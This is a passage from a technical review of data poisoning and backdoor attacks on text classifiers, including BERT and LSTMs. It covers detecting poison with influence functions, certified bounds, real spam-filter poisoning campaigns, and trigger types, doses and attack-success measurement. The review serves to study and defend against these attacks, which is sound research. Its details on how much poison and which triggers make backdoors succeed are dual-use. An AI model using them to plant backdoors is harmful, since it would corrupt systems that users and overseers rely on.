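Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring the Effect of Training Data on Deep Learning Predictions*, planted 20 images with a red square and a false label among about 50,000 small colour photographs. When they ranked the training images by influence function, the top 190 included only 2 of the 20, for a precision of about 1 per cent and a recall of 10 per cent.

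They then measured leave-one-out effects directly by training 39 models, each without one image. Many of the poisoned images had effects nearly as small as those of clean images, presumably because the rest of the poison kept the backdoor working. Even a more accurate estimate of the leave-one-out effect would therefore have missed these images.

Lin and colleagues trained many models on random subsets of different sizes and used regression to estimate each example's average effect. In a small subset, most of the poison may be absent, so adding one more poisoned example can make a difference. When the models were trained from scratch, the method found 59 per cent of the 20 poisoned images with 95 per cent precision.

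The method worked better on text. Lin and colleagues divided about a million Amazon reviews into 1,000 groups and planted a trigger sentence in 1,030 reviews across 11 of the groups. A recurrent network, from the family that includes the LSTM, classified the reviews as positive or not. The method identified the poisoned groups with 99.0 per cent precision and 97.3 per cent recall, but it required fine-tuning about 2,600 copies of the model. Finding 11 groups among 1,000 is also much easier than finding 1,030 reviews among a million.

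More recent influence methods have had similar trouble with images. *Δ-Influence* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) tested EK-FAC and TRAK against three attacks on each of two photograph datasets, with poison rates between 0.25 and 1 per cent. Precision was never above 3.2 per cent for EK-FAC or 1.9 per cent for TRAK. Recall varied from 17 to 100 per cent, so in some cases the methods missed most of the poison and in others they found it only by flagging thousands of clean images. In one case, EK-FAC had an area under the ROC curve of 0.94, but it flagged about 13,000 of the 50,000 training images to find 121 of the 125 poisoned ones, a precision of 0.9 per cent.

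Their own method, Δ-Influence, resembles Li's inversion of meaning. It takes one test image that the attack is known to affect, gives it a random label and blurs, rotates or recolours it, then recomputes the EK-FAC scores. It flags a training image as poisoned if the image's influence drops sharply under nearly all of these changes. Retraining without the flagged images reduced the attack's success rate to below 5 per cent in all six cases, compared with three for EK-FAC. Precision was higher than EK-FAC's but still low, between 2 and 37 per cent.

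One of these cases raises doubts about how to score detection. In a clean-label attack called Witches' Brew, Δ-Influence found only 19.4 per cent of the 500 poisoned images, and its area under the ROC curve was 0.38, worse than chance. Yet retraining without the images it flagged ended the attack, while removing the other 80.6 per cent of the poison left the attack's success rate at 100 per cent. Li and colleagues conclude that only a few of the poisoned images were responsible for the attack. If so, the method may have found all of the responsible images despite its low recall.

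However, the two removed sets also differed in how many clean images they contained. At a precision of 3.3 per cent, the flagged set must have contained about 2,900 images, most of them clean, while the other set contained about 400 images, all poisoned. Removing so many clean images could itself have weakened the attack. A fairer comparison would remove only the 97 detected poisoned images, or add to the other set about as many clean images as the flagged set contained.

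### Detection without prediction

A score can find flipped labels just because they have high training loss. A score that multiplied each text's training loss by a random positive number would probably still find many of them, but it would give no information about how removing a text affects the model's other predictions.

Zhang and Amiri (2025), in *Toward Efficient Influence Function*, provide evidence that a method can detect mislabelled examples well without estimating influence accurately. They flipped 20 per cent of the labels in several text datasets and fine-tuned RoBERTa by training only small matrices added to the network. They then scored each training text by its influence on the validation loss. On SST-2, the full influence formula detected the flipped labels with an area under the ROC curve of 0.80. Four approximations to it scored about 0.93, including one that kept only a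 random selection of the entries in each gradient. Detection performance is therefore not a reliable measure of how accurately a method computes the formula. On the three other datasets reported, the best approximations did about as well as the full formula.

In the "great" example, removing a negative review changes the weight about four times as much as removing a positive one, and the ordinary influence function predicts this correctly. GAS rescales every review's gradient to length 1, so its predicted changes are equal in size. It may therefore be better for finding a group of poisoned reviews but worse for predicting the effect of removing a single review.

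Planted poison may also be easier to find than the natural causes of a model's behaviour. The poisoned texts often share a trigger or resemble the target, and a small group of them accounts for the whole effect. Counting shared words might find many of them. If a model labels a sarcastic review as favourable, however, the cause may be thousands of sincere reviews that use the same words of praise, each with a tiny effect. Researchers then have no list of responsible texts from which to calculate precision or recall.

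Hammoudeh and Lowd also tested their scores without planted examples, by removing up to 30 per cent of a set of ordinary photographs and retraining 20 models for each ranking. Removing the images ranked highest by the rescaled scores raised the error on a chosen test image at least as much as removing those ranked highest by the original scores. Rescaling can therefore help find influential groups that nobody planted, at least among images.

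## Poisoning that lowers accuracy or changes one prediction: proofs and experiments on linear classifiers

Finding poisoned examples matters most when a few of them can do serious harm. Researchers measure the harm from attacks on overall accuracy by the rise in test error at a given poison rate. If 3 per cent poison takes a spam filter's error from 3 to 24 per cent, the rise is 21 percentage points. *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* (Suya, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) calls an attack effective if the rise exceeds the poison rate. Poison rates in these studies are percentages of the clean data, so a 3 per cent rate adds 124 messages to Enron's 4,137 training emails, making up 2.9 per cent of the final training set.

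### Two nested optimisations

The attacker chooses poisoned examples, and the learner then fits a model to everything it receives. This gives one optimisation inside another:

$$\max_{D_p \subseteq C,\;|D_p| \le \epsilon n}\;\text{error}(\hat\theta) \qquad\text{where}\qquad \hat\theta = \arg\min_\theta \sum_{z \in D_c \cup D_p} L(z;\theta)$$

Here $D_c$ is the clean training set of $n$ examples, $D_p$ is the poison, $\epsilon$ is the poison rate and $C$ is the set of examples that the attacker may use. For a spam filter, $C$ might contain every possible list of word counts.

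The inner problem is ordinary training, which is easy for a linear classifier. The outer problem is hard because the poison affects the test error only through the trained weights, so checking each candidate poison set requires retraining the classifier. Attackers therefore use approximations, some based on influence functions. An attack found this way proves that poisoning can raise the error by at least that much, but a better attack may exist.

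The permitted set $C$ can matter more than the number of poisoned texts. Suppose an attacker adds negative reviews to the "great" example, where 80 of 100 reviews are positive. Once the added reviews contain "great" more than 60 times in total, the word's weight turns negative and the error on the original reviews rises from 20 to 80 per cent. This takes 61 reviews if each may contain the word only once, but just two if each may repeat it 31 times.

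### A bound on the worst case

A defence that stops every known attack may still fail against a new one. In *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017) calculated an approximate upper bound on the damage any attack can do to a learner that removes outliers before training. They assume the attacker knows the clean data and the defence, and can add examples but not alter existing ones. The defence combines two filters. One removes examples that are too far from their class average, and the other does the same but measures distance only along the line between the two class averages. Let $F$ be the set of examples that would pass both filters.

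The argument starts from the loss on new texts, which should be close to the average loss on the clean training data. Losses are never negative, so adding the loss on the surviving poison can only make the total larger. The learner picks the weights that minimise this total, which therefore cannot exceed the total at any other weights $\theta$. With $\theta$ fixed, the attacker can do no better than repeat the one permitted example with the highest loss. The ceiling is then

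$$U(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{z \in D_c} L(z;\theta) + \epsilon \max_{z \in F} L(z;\theta)$$

Every choice of $\theta$ gives a valid ceiling, and the lowest ceiling is the most informative. Steinhardt and colleagues search for it by repeatedly finding the permitted example with the highest loss under the current weights, then adjusting the weights to reduce the loss on that example and the clean data. The examples found this way also form an attack. For a convex loss and a large dataset, the total training loss under this attack approaches the ceiling, as long as the search can find the highest-loss permitted example at each step.

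The bound depends on two assumptions:

- The dataset is large enough, and the model regularised enough, for training loss and test loss to be close.
- Outliers in the clean data have little effect on the model. The derivation keeps all the clean examples, although the filters would delete some of them.

Even when both hold, the ceiling can be well above the real damage. In the "great" example, suppose the attacker is limited to three reviews, each containing the word at most once. The lowest ceiling on the average clean loss is then 0.547, but the worst attack, three negative reviews containing "great", raises that loss only from 0.500 to 0.502. Most of the gap is the loss on the poisoned reviews, which the model doesn't fit. The ceiling is tight when the model can fit the poison as well as the clean data.

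Steinhardt and colleagues first assumed, unrealistically, that the filters could use the true class averages, which no poison could shift. Under this assumption, classifiers trained on two image datasets resisted attack, one of handwritten 1s and 7s and the other of photographs of dogs and fish. With 30 per cent poison, the ceilings on test error were 7 and 10 per cent respectively, and no attack they tried raised the error above 4 per cent.

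The same filters did not protect IMDB. Adding 3 per cent poison, or 750 reviews, raised the test error of a linear SVM from 12 to 23 per cent. On both IMDB and Enron, the certified upper bound on the damage was far above what the attack achieved, partly because the calculation allowed fractional word counts and partly because the search for valid whole-number counts was only approximate. The evidence that IMDB is vulnerable therefore comes from the attack, and it remained unclear how much more damage a better attack could do. Koh and colleagues later found stronger attacks. With 3 per cent poison, these raised the error from 3 to 24 per cent on Enron and from 12 to 29 per cent on IMDB, despite a range of outlier filters.

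The earlier resistance to 30 per cent poison depended on knowing the true class averages, but a real defender has to estimate them from data that may already contain poison. When Steinhardt and colleagues estimated the averages this way, 30 per cent poison raised the error from 1 to 40 per cent on the digits and from 1 to 22 per cent on the dogs and fish. Both datasets were still safe at poison rates up to 5 per cent.

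### Why some datasets are easier to poison

Suya and colleagues ran four leading attacks on linear classifiers with no filter. The attacks mostly did about equally well on any one dataset, but the results differed greatly between datasets. This suggests that the damage depended more on the data than on the choice of attack.

To explain the differences, they looked at the score that the clean model gives each example, and measured three things:

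- separability, the distance between the average scores of the two classes
- standard deviation, how much the scores vary within a class
- constraint size, the distance between the lowest and highest scores that a permitted poisoned example could have

A dataset should resist poisoning if the distance between its classes is large compared with both the spread within each class and the range in which poison points can be placed. The table gives results for a linear SVM with 3 per cent poison.

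| Dataset | Error before poisoning | Rise in error (points) | Separability / standard deviation | Separability / constraint size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits 1 and 7 | 1.2% | 2.4 | 6.25 | 0.23 |
| Digits 6 and 9 | 0.3% | 2.7 | 6.92 | 0.24 |
| Adult (census records) | 21.5% | 3.2 | 9.65 | 0.33 |
| Digits 4 and 9 | 4.3% | 6.6 | 4.44 | 0.14 |
| Dogs and fish | 0.8% | 7.9 | 5.14 | 0.05 |
| Enron | 2.9% | 31.9 | 1.18 | 0.01 |
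| Enron, filtered | 0.2% | 33.1 | 1.18 | 0.01 |

(The two ratios use only the test examples that the clean model classified correctly.)

A model's error before poisoning is a poor predictor of how much poisoning will raise it. The Adult dataset had by far the highest error before poisoning, but that error barely rose. Suya and colleagues made the filtered Enron set by removing the 3 per cent of emails closest to the clean model's boundary. The resulting spam filter was nearly perfect before poisoning but just as easy to poison.

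They proved that the three quantities matter in a simplified case, where each example is a single number, both classes follow normal distributions with the same variance, and the weight can only be 1 or −1. The best attack puts all the poison at the extremes of the permitted range, with misleading labels. It either reverses the sign of the weight or moves the boundary between the classes. For real datasets they have only an upper bound,

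$$\text{error} \le L(\theta_c) + \epsilon\,\ell(\text{constraint size})$$

where $L(\theta_c)$ is the clean model's average loss on clean data and, for an SVM, $\ell(t) = 1 + t$. Suppose the class averages are two units apart. With the ratio for the digits 1 and 7, the constraint size is about 8.7 and the second term is 0.29, a large allowance next to an observed rise of 2.4 points. With Enron's ratio, the constraint size is 200 and the second term is 6. An error rate cannot exceed 1, so the bound gives no information about Enron.

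The pattern across datasets is a correlation, but two experiments suggest that allowing poisoned points a wider range of values increases the damage. Letting poisoned pixels take values up to 3 instead of 1 raised the damage on the digits 1 and 7 from 2.2 to 4.4 points. On Enron, adding the two filters that Steinhardt and colleagues used raised the ratio of separability to constraint size from 0.01 to 0.11 and reduced the increase in error slightly, from 31.9 to 25.6 points.

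Word counts make both ratios low. Most of IMDB's word features carry little information about whether a review is favourable. Steinhardt and colleagues attribute their attack's success to these features, which give an attacker more ways to build a poisoned review without moving the classes further apart. A word can also appear any number of times unless a filter sets a limit, whereas a pixel has a maximum value. Many words are also rare, so few clean texts constrain their weights.

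Better features might make linear classifiers more resistant to poisoning. Suya and colleagues trained such classifiers to tell trucks from ships, using features from image networks of increasing quality. As the features improved, both ratios rose and poisoning did less damage, with a correlation of −0.98 between the damage and each ratio. A linear classifier might likewise resist poisoning better with BERT features than with word counts, but this experiment used only images.

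### The fewest label changes that flip one prediction

An attacker who cares about a single text can leave overall accuracy alone. In November 2025, Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues (2025), in *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning*, studied an attacker who can only change training labels, and who knows that the victim will train a linear classifier but not how. They define a dataset's robustness for a target text $x_t$ and a desired label $y_t$ as

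$$r = \min_{f:\,f(x_t)=y_t}\;\#\{i : f(x_i) \ne y_i\}$$

where $f$ ranges over all linear classifiers. In words, they take the classifiers that give the target the desired label, pick the one that disagrees with the fewest training labels, and count the disagreements. Changing those labels would make the classifier fit the training set perfectly.

They proved that deciding whether $r$ is below a given number is NP-complete, so no efficient algorithm can handle every case unless P equals NP. The proof starts from vertex cover, the known hard problem of finding a small set of points in a network that touches every link. They turn each point into a negative training example and each link into a positive one, so that changing a point's label corresponds to choosing that point.

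Gupta and colleagues cannot compute $r$ exactly for large datasets, so they compute a lower and an upper bound. For the lower bound, they split the training data into parts, solve each part exactly with an integer program and add the results. The sum cannot exceed $r$, because the best classifier for the whole dataset is also a candidate for every part. For the upper bound, they add many copies of the target text with the desired label, train a classifier and count the original training labels it gets wrong.

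Across 15 datasets, the average upper bound ranged from about 1 to 31 per cent of the training labels. In one case, changing the labels of two of 1,404 handwritten digits made a linear classifier label a 0 as a 4. The table gives averages for three text datasets, along with how often a retrained model gave the desired label. It also includes results from an earlier method that uses influence functions and requires knowing the victim's model and loss.

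| Dataset and features | Training texts | Lower bound | Upper bound | Desired label after retraining | Labels changed, influence method | Desired label after retraining, influence method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST, bag of words | 6,920 | 0.96 | 1,758 | 99% | 67 | 61% |
| SST, BERT | 6,920 | 0.00 | 1,142 | 97% | 248 | 52% |
| Tweets, bag of words | 18,000 | 7.70 | 4,256 | 100% | 216 | 54% |
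| Tweets, BERT | 18,000 | 0.32 | 3,795 | 99% | 344 | 55% |
| Essays, bag of words | 11,678 | 0.00 | 496 | 21% | 1,665 | 50% |
| Essays, BERT | 11,678 | 0.00 | 351 | 22% | 1,245 | 39% |

(The influence method did not find a set of labels for every target, and its label counts cover only the targets where it did.)

The range for the film reviews in SST, from 1 to 1,758, hardly narrows down $r$. Also, $r$ can be larger than the number of labels an attacker needs to change, because it counts every training text that the new classifier gets wrong, including texts that any linear classifier would get wrong without an attack. Noisy text datasets therefore have high values. In the "great" example, $r$ is 80 for a target review that contains the word once, because a classifier has to label all 100 identical reviews negative to make the target negative. Yet changing 31 labels is enough to fool a logistic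 regression, since negative reviews then outnumber positive ones by 51 to 49. The influence method's results on SST fit this pattern, as it changed 67 labels on average, about 1 per cent, and got the desired label 61 per cent of the time.

For the essays, the error is in the other direction. Changing 496 labels produced the desired prediction only 21 per cent of the time, because training on the changed labels need not produce the classifier the attacker intended. So the high figures for SST and the tweets are weak evidence of safety, and the low figures for the essays are weak evidence of danger.

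### Spam and toxicity filters in use

Spammers have tried to poison working filters on a large scale, mainly through false labels, but there is little public evidence of how much damage they did. *Using All the Tools at Our Disposal to Stop Spam Scams* (Scarrow, 2010) describes a lawsuit in which Microsoft alleged that spammers had opened millions of Hotmail accounts and hired people to mark spam as legitimate. *Spam or ham?* (Ramachandran, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2011) examined four months of user votes at a large web mail provider and detected 1.1 million accounts that spammers had probably taken over to vote "not spam". *Attacks against machine learning* (Bursztein, 2018) reports at least four large attempts to skew Gmail's spam classifier between late November 2017 and early 2018, again through false "not spam" reports. BuzzFeed News' *Racist Social Media Users Have A New Code To Avoid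 Censorship* describes an attempt against a toxicity filter, "Operation Google", in which users of the message board 4chan adopted "Google" as a racial slur, hoping that Google's filter would learn to block the company's own name.

Real spammers also know much less than the attackers in the proofs, who can see the clean training data. Graham-Cumming (2006), in *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?*, tried an attack that needs no such knowledge. He sent a filter spam messages that each contained one random eight-letter word, to dilute the evidence from real spam words. It took 341,700 of these messages to get 101 of 3,417 real spam emails delivered. He concluded that poisoning was real "but either impractical or defeatable". Two years later, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues showed that an attacker who controlled 1 per cent of the training messages could make the SpamBayes filter useless. Mason (2008)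 replied on the SpamBayes mailing list, in *interesting paper*, that he had not seen spammers use a very similar attack published in 2004.

### What a convex bound can tell us about a neural network

Steinhardt and colleagues warn that their bound does not hold for non-convex losses, because an attacker might steer training into a bad local minimum. The derivation requires the learner to find the weights with the lowest total loss, which is not guaranteed for an LSTM or a fine-tuned BERT. The assumption that training and test loss are close can also fail, because a network that memorises every training text, including the poison, has almost no training loss even if it makes many mistakes on new texts.

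The bound can still apply to a linear classifier on top of a frozen network, if the attacker cannot alter the network and the defender can work out which features a poisoned text could produce. It does not apply when training also changes the network's layers, as in Han and colleagues' BERT.

The explanation for why datasets differ only partly carries over to neural networks. Suya and colleagues measured their ratios on the last-layer features of image networks and compared them with the results of published attacks at a 3 per cent poison rate. For two similar small networks, the dataset with the worse ratios had the larger rise in error. The error rose by 4.3 points on CIFAR-10 photographs, whose classes were less separable, and by 1.1 points on MNIST digits. But when they compared the small MNIST network with a larger network on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-10 had the better ratios and its error still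 rose more, by 13.7 points against 9.6.

The two MNIST figures, 1.1 and 9.6, come from the same type of small network, but a newer attack produced the larger one. Without a bound, readers could easily have mistaken the first result for evidence that the network was robust.

Certificates exist for neural networks, but they are loose. One method splits the training data into many parts, trains a separate model on each and takes a majority vote. The method doesn't require convexity, because a poisoned example can affect only the models trained on it. However, the calculation assumes that a single poisoned example completely corrupts any model trained on it. With 1,200 parts on MNIST, Suya and colleagues report a certified accuracy of zero at a poison rate of 1 per cent. Yet the best attack they knew of, using 3 per cent poison, only lowered an ordinary network's accuracy from over 99 to about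 90 per cent. For a large language model, the method would also require training many separate models, each on a small share of the data.

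## Backdoor experiments: measuring success and its dependence on dose

Measuring a backdoor requires test texts that contain the trigger, unlike measuring a loss of overall accuracy. The attack success rate on those texts usually rises with the number of poisoned examples. The rate can be high for reasons unrelated to poisoning, so it means little unless compared with the rate for a clean model.

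### Measuring attack success rate

Suppose an attacker wants a film-review model to label any review with the trigger as positive. A careful experiment has six steps:

1. Train one model on the clean training set and another on the poisoned set, with the same settings.
2. Take test reviews that are truly negative and add the trigger to each.
3. Count how many of them the poisoned model labels positive. Their share is the attack success rate.
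4. Count how many of the same reviews the clean model labels positive.
5. Compare the two models' accuracy on ordinary test reviews.
6. Repeat everything with several random seeds and report the spread.

The effect of the poison is the poisoned model's rate minus the clean model's rate.

Suppose there are 400 triggered negative reviews. The poisoned model labels 372 of them positive (93 per cent) and the clean model labels 28 positive (7 per cent), so poisoning accounts for the difference of 86 percentage points. The clean model's 28 mistakes are ordinary errors, which it would probably have made without the trigger. *A Survey on Backdoor Attack and Defense in Natural Language Processing* (2022) describes a similar measure, the label flip rate, which counts only the texts that the model assigns to the target class because of the attack.

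Leaving out positive reviews matters because a model that labels them positive is correct. If the test also included 400 triggered positive reviews and the clean model labelled 372 of them correctly, its success rate would be 400 out of 800, or 50 per cent, without any poisoning.

### Triggers that work without poison

Many experiments skip the clean model in step 4. Shen, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Rethink the Evaluation for Attack Strength of Backdoor Attacks*, showed how much this can matter. They tested clean and poisoned models on the same triggered texts. Some attacks inserted a rare word, while others rewrote the whole text in a particular sentence structure or literary style. The table gives some of their results on SST-2, in per cent.

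| Trigger | Model | Clean model | Poisoned model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare word | BERT | 8.9 | 100 | 91.1 |
| Sentence structure | LSTM | 47.6 | 93.1 | 45.5 |
| Sentence structure | BERT | 25.5 | 98.2 | 72.7 |
| Biblical style | BERT | 80.0 | 94.7 | 14.7 |

All four poisoned models look thoroughly compromised, but poisoning raised the attack success rate six times as much with the rare word as with the biblical style. For the sentence-structure trigger, the LSTM and BERT are 5 points apart on attack success rate but 27 points apart on the increase over a clean model. Because poisoning can add at most 20 points when a clean model is already at 80 per cent, it is best to report both the clean and poisoned models' rates.

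Shen and colleagues give two reasons why clean models fail on rewritten texts. Rewriting can produce odd sentences unlike anything in the training data, and it can change what the text means. If a rewritten negative review reads as positive, a model that labels it positive is correct, but the experiment counts that label as a successful attack.

Gupta, Yan and Ren (2022), in *BITE*, measured how often this happens by asking people to label 60 rewritten SST-2 texts for each kind of trigger. With the sentence-structure trigger, 62 per cent of the texts kept their original label, compared with 80 per cent for the biblical style. In the same study, the sentence-structure trigger had an attack success rate of 30.9 per cent on a poisoned BERT. That is less than the 38 per cent of texts whose label had changed, so every success could in principle have been a correct answer.

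The rate at which a clean model gives the target label in one paper cannot serve as the baseline for another. With the biblical style, the poisoned BERT in *BITE* gave the target label to 17 per cent of texts, far below the 80 per cent that Shen and colleagues found for a clean BERT. The rewritten test texts must have differed greatly between the two studies.

### Near-miss triggers

A backdoor may respond to more than its exact trigger. A model poisoned with "I watched this 3D movie last weekend" might also respond to "I watched this movie", which many honest reviewers write. Researchers test for this by repeating the measurement with a near miss in place of the trigger, such as part of the phrase, a synonym or a paraphrase. In the invented example, suppose the poisoned model labels 60 of the 400 near-miss reviews positive (15 per cent) and the clean model again labels 28. The near miss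 has an effect of 8 percentage points, compared with 86 for the real trigger, so the model has learned something close to the exact phrase. A near-miss rate of 90 per cent would mean that ordinary reviewers could set off the backdoor by accident.

Yavuz and Gursoy (2024), in *Injecting Bias into Text Classification Models using Backdoor Attacks*, used inputs similar to the trigger to test whether a model had acquired a general bias. They poisoned the training data so that sentiment models would label a review negative if it praised a male actor as, for example, "powerful". They then tested the models with "robust", a word that never appeared in the poison, and with machine paraphrases of the triggered reviews. For BERT on IMDB at a poison rate of 1 per cent, the attack success rate was 100 per cent with the exact trigger, 24 per cent with the synonym and 1 per cent with paraphrases. At a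 poison rate of 3 per cent, the success rate with the synonym also reached 100 per cent, but with paraphrases it reached only 7 per cent.

Yavuz and Gursoy conclude that the bias goes beyond memorising a trigger phrase. But the synonym test changes only one word of the phrase, so a model that had memorised just the other words would also pass. At 10 per cent poison, BERT's rate stayed at 100 per cent for five replacements for "powerful", including words as distant in meaning as "likeable", which suggests this kind of memorisation. Testing the same phrase about an actress, or with an insulting adjective, would help to distinguish a bias from a memorised phrase.

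The synonym results are also erratic. For RoBERTa on SST, they were 100, 0, 3, 70 and 100 per cent as the poison rate rose from 1 to 15 per cent. Dose alone is unlikely to produce this pattern. Yavuz and Gursoy give one figure per setting and don't report the spread across seeds, so differences between training runs could easily be responsible.

### Dose and response

Dai and Chen provide the clearest dose-response data for an LSTM. They added between 50 and 500 poisoned reviews to 10,000 IMDB reviews, using trigger sentences of three lengths. They tested each model on 300 triggered negative reviews and averaged the results over five runs. The table gives the attack success rates as percentages.

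| Poison count | Poison rate | 5-word trigger | 10-word trigger | 15-word trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.5% | 57.5 | 72.6 | 78.4 |
| 100 | 1% | 82.0 | 90.3 | 95.5 |
| 200 | 2% | 96.8 | 98.2 | 98.3 |
| 300 | 3% | 99.3 | 99.1 | 99.7 |
| 500 | 5% | 98.6 | 99.7 | 99.4 |

The success rate rises steeply up to about 200 poisoned reviews and then levels off. A longer trigger helps at low doses but not above 2 per cent. Clean accuracy was 84.5 per cent without poison and never fell below 83.4 per cent with it, so a routine accuracy check would not have exposed the attack. Dai and Chen did not report how the clean model labelled the triggered reviews. Judging by its accuracy, it would have labelled roughly 15 per cent of them positive, so the poison would account for about 40 percentage points of the success rate in the weakest case.

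The curves are very different on other data. In *Strategic Sample Selection for Improved Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in Text Classification*, Kirci and Gursoy (2025) used a style trigger and left all labels correct. On IMDB, the attack success rate was already close to 100 per cent at a poison rate of 1 to 2 per cent. On a set of forum comments labelled as hateful or clean, it rose from 0 to only about 60 per cent as the poison rate went from 0.5 to 10 per cent, with smaller gains after 5 per cent.

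The number of poisoned texts does not explain the gap. Ten per cent of the 7,703 forum comments is 770 texts, while 2 per cent of the 22,500 IMDB reviews is 450. Length may partly explain it. The average IMDB review has 234 words and the average comment has 18, so a style that runs through a whole review gives the model far more to recognise. Kirci and Gursoy did not test this explanation.

They also selected which texts to poison instead of choosing them at random. Across 48 combinations of model, dataset and trigger, all at 2 per cent poison, their best selection method averaged a 68 per cent success rate, against 42 per cent for random selection. Their dose curves therefore apply to a more capable attacker than one who poisons texts at random.

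The dose needed also depends on how common the trigger is in clean data, because training on clean texts that contain it makes the model less likely to associate it with one label. Yavuz and Gursoy tested this with a logistic regression on document vectors (lists of numbers that each summarise a text). At 5 per cent poison on IMDB, the attack success rate was 42 per cent for "powerful", which occurs 980 times in the data, 91 per cent for "capable" (433 times) and 100 per cent for "vigorous" (18 times). BERT reached 100 per cent with all three words, so the trigger's frequency had no visible effect on it at this dose.

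*BadNL* (2020) reports a similar pattern for verb tenses. In IMDB, 44 per cent of reviews contained the common tense, and using it as the trigger instead of a rare tense lowered the attack success rate by about 10 per cent. In SST-5, a version of the Sentiment Treebank with five labels, only 5.3 per cent of texts contained the common tense, and switching to it made almost no difference. But the IMDB model was an LSTM and the SST-5 model was BERT-Large, so the contrast could be due to the model instead of the data.

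### False labels and correct labels

Gupta and Krishna (2023), in *Adversarial Clean Label Backdoor Attacks and Defenses on Text Classification Systems*, measured how much more poison an attacker needs when the labels are correct rather than false, using BERT and a rare-word trigger. On SST-2, with 60,614 training texts, fewer than 300 falsely labelled examples gave an attack success rate of 100 per cent, whereas an attacker needed almost 3,000 correctly labelled ones. On MultiNLI, the figures were under 300 and about 1,500.

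The formula for logistic regression suggests why. Each training text that contains the trigger changes the trigger's weight in proportion to the text's training error, which is the probability that the model gives to the wrong label. Suppose the model scores a clearly negative review −3 and a clearly positive one 3, and the attacker adds the trigger to both and labels both positive. The training errors are 0.95 for the negative review and 0.05 for the positive one, so the falsely labelled review initially changes the weight about 20 times as much. This is because the model has to rely on the trigger to fit the false label, while the rest of the positive review already predicts the correct one. The ratio changes during training, and BERT is not a logistic regression, so this explains the direction of the effect better than its size.

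Experiments on the Enron spam dataset show a limit of correctly labelled poison. The attacker wanted spam containing the trigger to be classified as legitimate, so all the poison had to be legitimate mail. Gupta and Krishna needed more than 10,000 such emails for a high attack success rate. Adding that many unbalanced the labels so much that clean accuracy fell from 99.4 to 52.5 per cent, a drop that anyone testing the filter would have noticed. With false labels, fewer than 300 emails were enough and accuracy barely changed.

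The tenfold gap on SST-2 depends on how the correct-label attack is carried out. Gupta and Krishna also tried a version that alters the texts before adding the trigger, and it needed only about a fifth as many examples. A defender who assumes that correctly labelled poison works only in large amounts could therefore underestimate the risk.

In *Triggerless Backdoor Attack for NLP Tasks with Clean Labels*, Gan, Li and colleagues (2021) report an attack success rate near 100 per cent on SST-2 with 40 correctly labelled texts. Their attack has no trigger. Each attempt is meant to change the prediction on one chosen text, and the success rate is the share of 300 attempts that worked. Changing one prediction is a much smaller task than making a model respond to a trigger in any text, so the 40 texts are not directly comparable with the 3,000.

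### Does the type of model matter?

Yavuz and Gursoy tested several types of model with the same trigger and false labels. The table gives attack success rates in per cent. "LR" is the logistic regression on document vectors, for which they report results only on IMDB.

| Poison rate | LR, IMDB | LSTM, IMDB | BERT, IMDB | RoBERTa, IMDB | LSTM, SST | BERT, SST | RoBERTa, SST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
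| 1% | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 3% | 6 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 5% | 42 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 10% | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 15% | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 |

On SST, a poisoning rate of 1 per cent completely compromised BERT and RoBERTa, but even 15 per cent had no measurable effect on the LSTM. Yavuz and Gursoy conclude that modern, larger models are at greater risk. If so, a poisoning experiment on an LSTM could badly understate the danger to a language model, which is much more like BERT.

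However, the comparison changes several things at once. BERT and RoBERTa have a different architecture from the LSTM and many more parameters. They were also pretrained on a large body of text, whereas the LSTM learned even its word vectors from the film reviews. The training recipe differed too. The LSTM had 32 hidden units and was trained at a low learning rate for up to 20 passes through the data, stopping early if the validation loss no longer improved.

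LSTMs can learn a backdoor. Dai and Chen's LSTM reached 82 to 95 per cent attack success with only 100 poisoned reviews, though it was larger and started from pretrained word vectors. Shen and colleagues' LSTM reached 98 per cent on both news topics and offensive tweets, where a clean LSTM scored about 5 per cent.

Kirci and Gursoy provide the most direct check, because their LSTM had the same number of hidden units, the same optimiser and the same learning rate as the one that appeared immune. The table gives attack success rates in per cent at a poisoning rate of 2 per cent, where the poisoned texts were chosen at random and had correct labels.

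| Trigger | LSTM, IMDB | BERT, IMDB | LSTM, SST-2 | BERT, SST-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inserted sentence | 13.0 | 10.0 | 86.7 | 76.3 |
| Inserted words | 41.8 | 6.5 | 85.5 | 93.1 |
| Style | 81.3 | 81.7 | 42.3 | 28.0 |
| Sentence structure | 83.7 | 40.7 | 35.7 | 36.3 |

The LSTM had the higher success rate in five of the eight comparisons, and two of BERT's three leads were under one point. Some of the LSTM's successes are probably ordinary errors, since it is the less accurate model, and the table has no clean baseline for comparison. But ordinary errors can hardly explain its rates above 85 per cent on SST-2, where its clean accuracy was about 81 per cent. A small LSTM trained with this recipe can therefore learn a backdoor from short film-review sentences, even when the labels are correct.

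Something else must have contributed to the zeros on SST. The trigger was made of common words, which may be harder for an LSTM without pretraining to recognise as a unit. The test texts may also have been unusual. With a clean accuracy of 79 per cent, the LSTM should have mislabelled some positive texts as negative even if the trigger had no effect, yet it mislabelled none at any of the five poison rates. If the test used only very obviously positive texts, the trigger would have needed a stronger effect to make the LSTM label them negative.

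An attack success rate of zero can also mean that training failed and the model learned nothing, including the backdoor. In one of Kirci and Gursoy's runs on SST-2, RoBERTa had a rate of 0 per cent and a clean accuracy of 49.9 per cent, about what it would get by giving every text the same label. Several of their runs on the forum comments had a rate of 0 per cent and a clean accuracy of exactly 86.0 per cent, which suggests that the model always chose the more common label.

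It is unclear whether architecture, pretraining or training recipe caused the difference that Yavuz and Gursoy found. Separating them would require training a BERT from random weights and an LSTM from pretrained word vectors on the same poisoned data, with several seeds for each. Size alone made little difference in *BITE*. With 1 per cent poison on SST-2, the attack success rates for three triggers were 17, 31 and 63 per cent on BERT-Base and 16, 29 and 61 per cent on BERT-Large, which has about three times as many parameters. This gives some support for using a small BERT as a proxy for a slightly larger one, but the gap in size between a small BERT and a large language model is far wider.

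### Comparing results across papers

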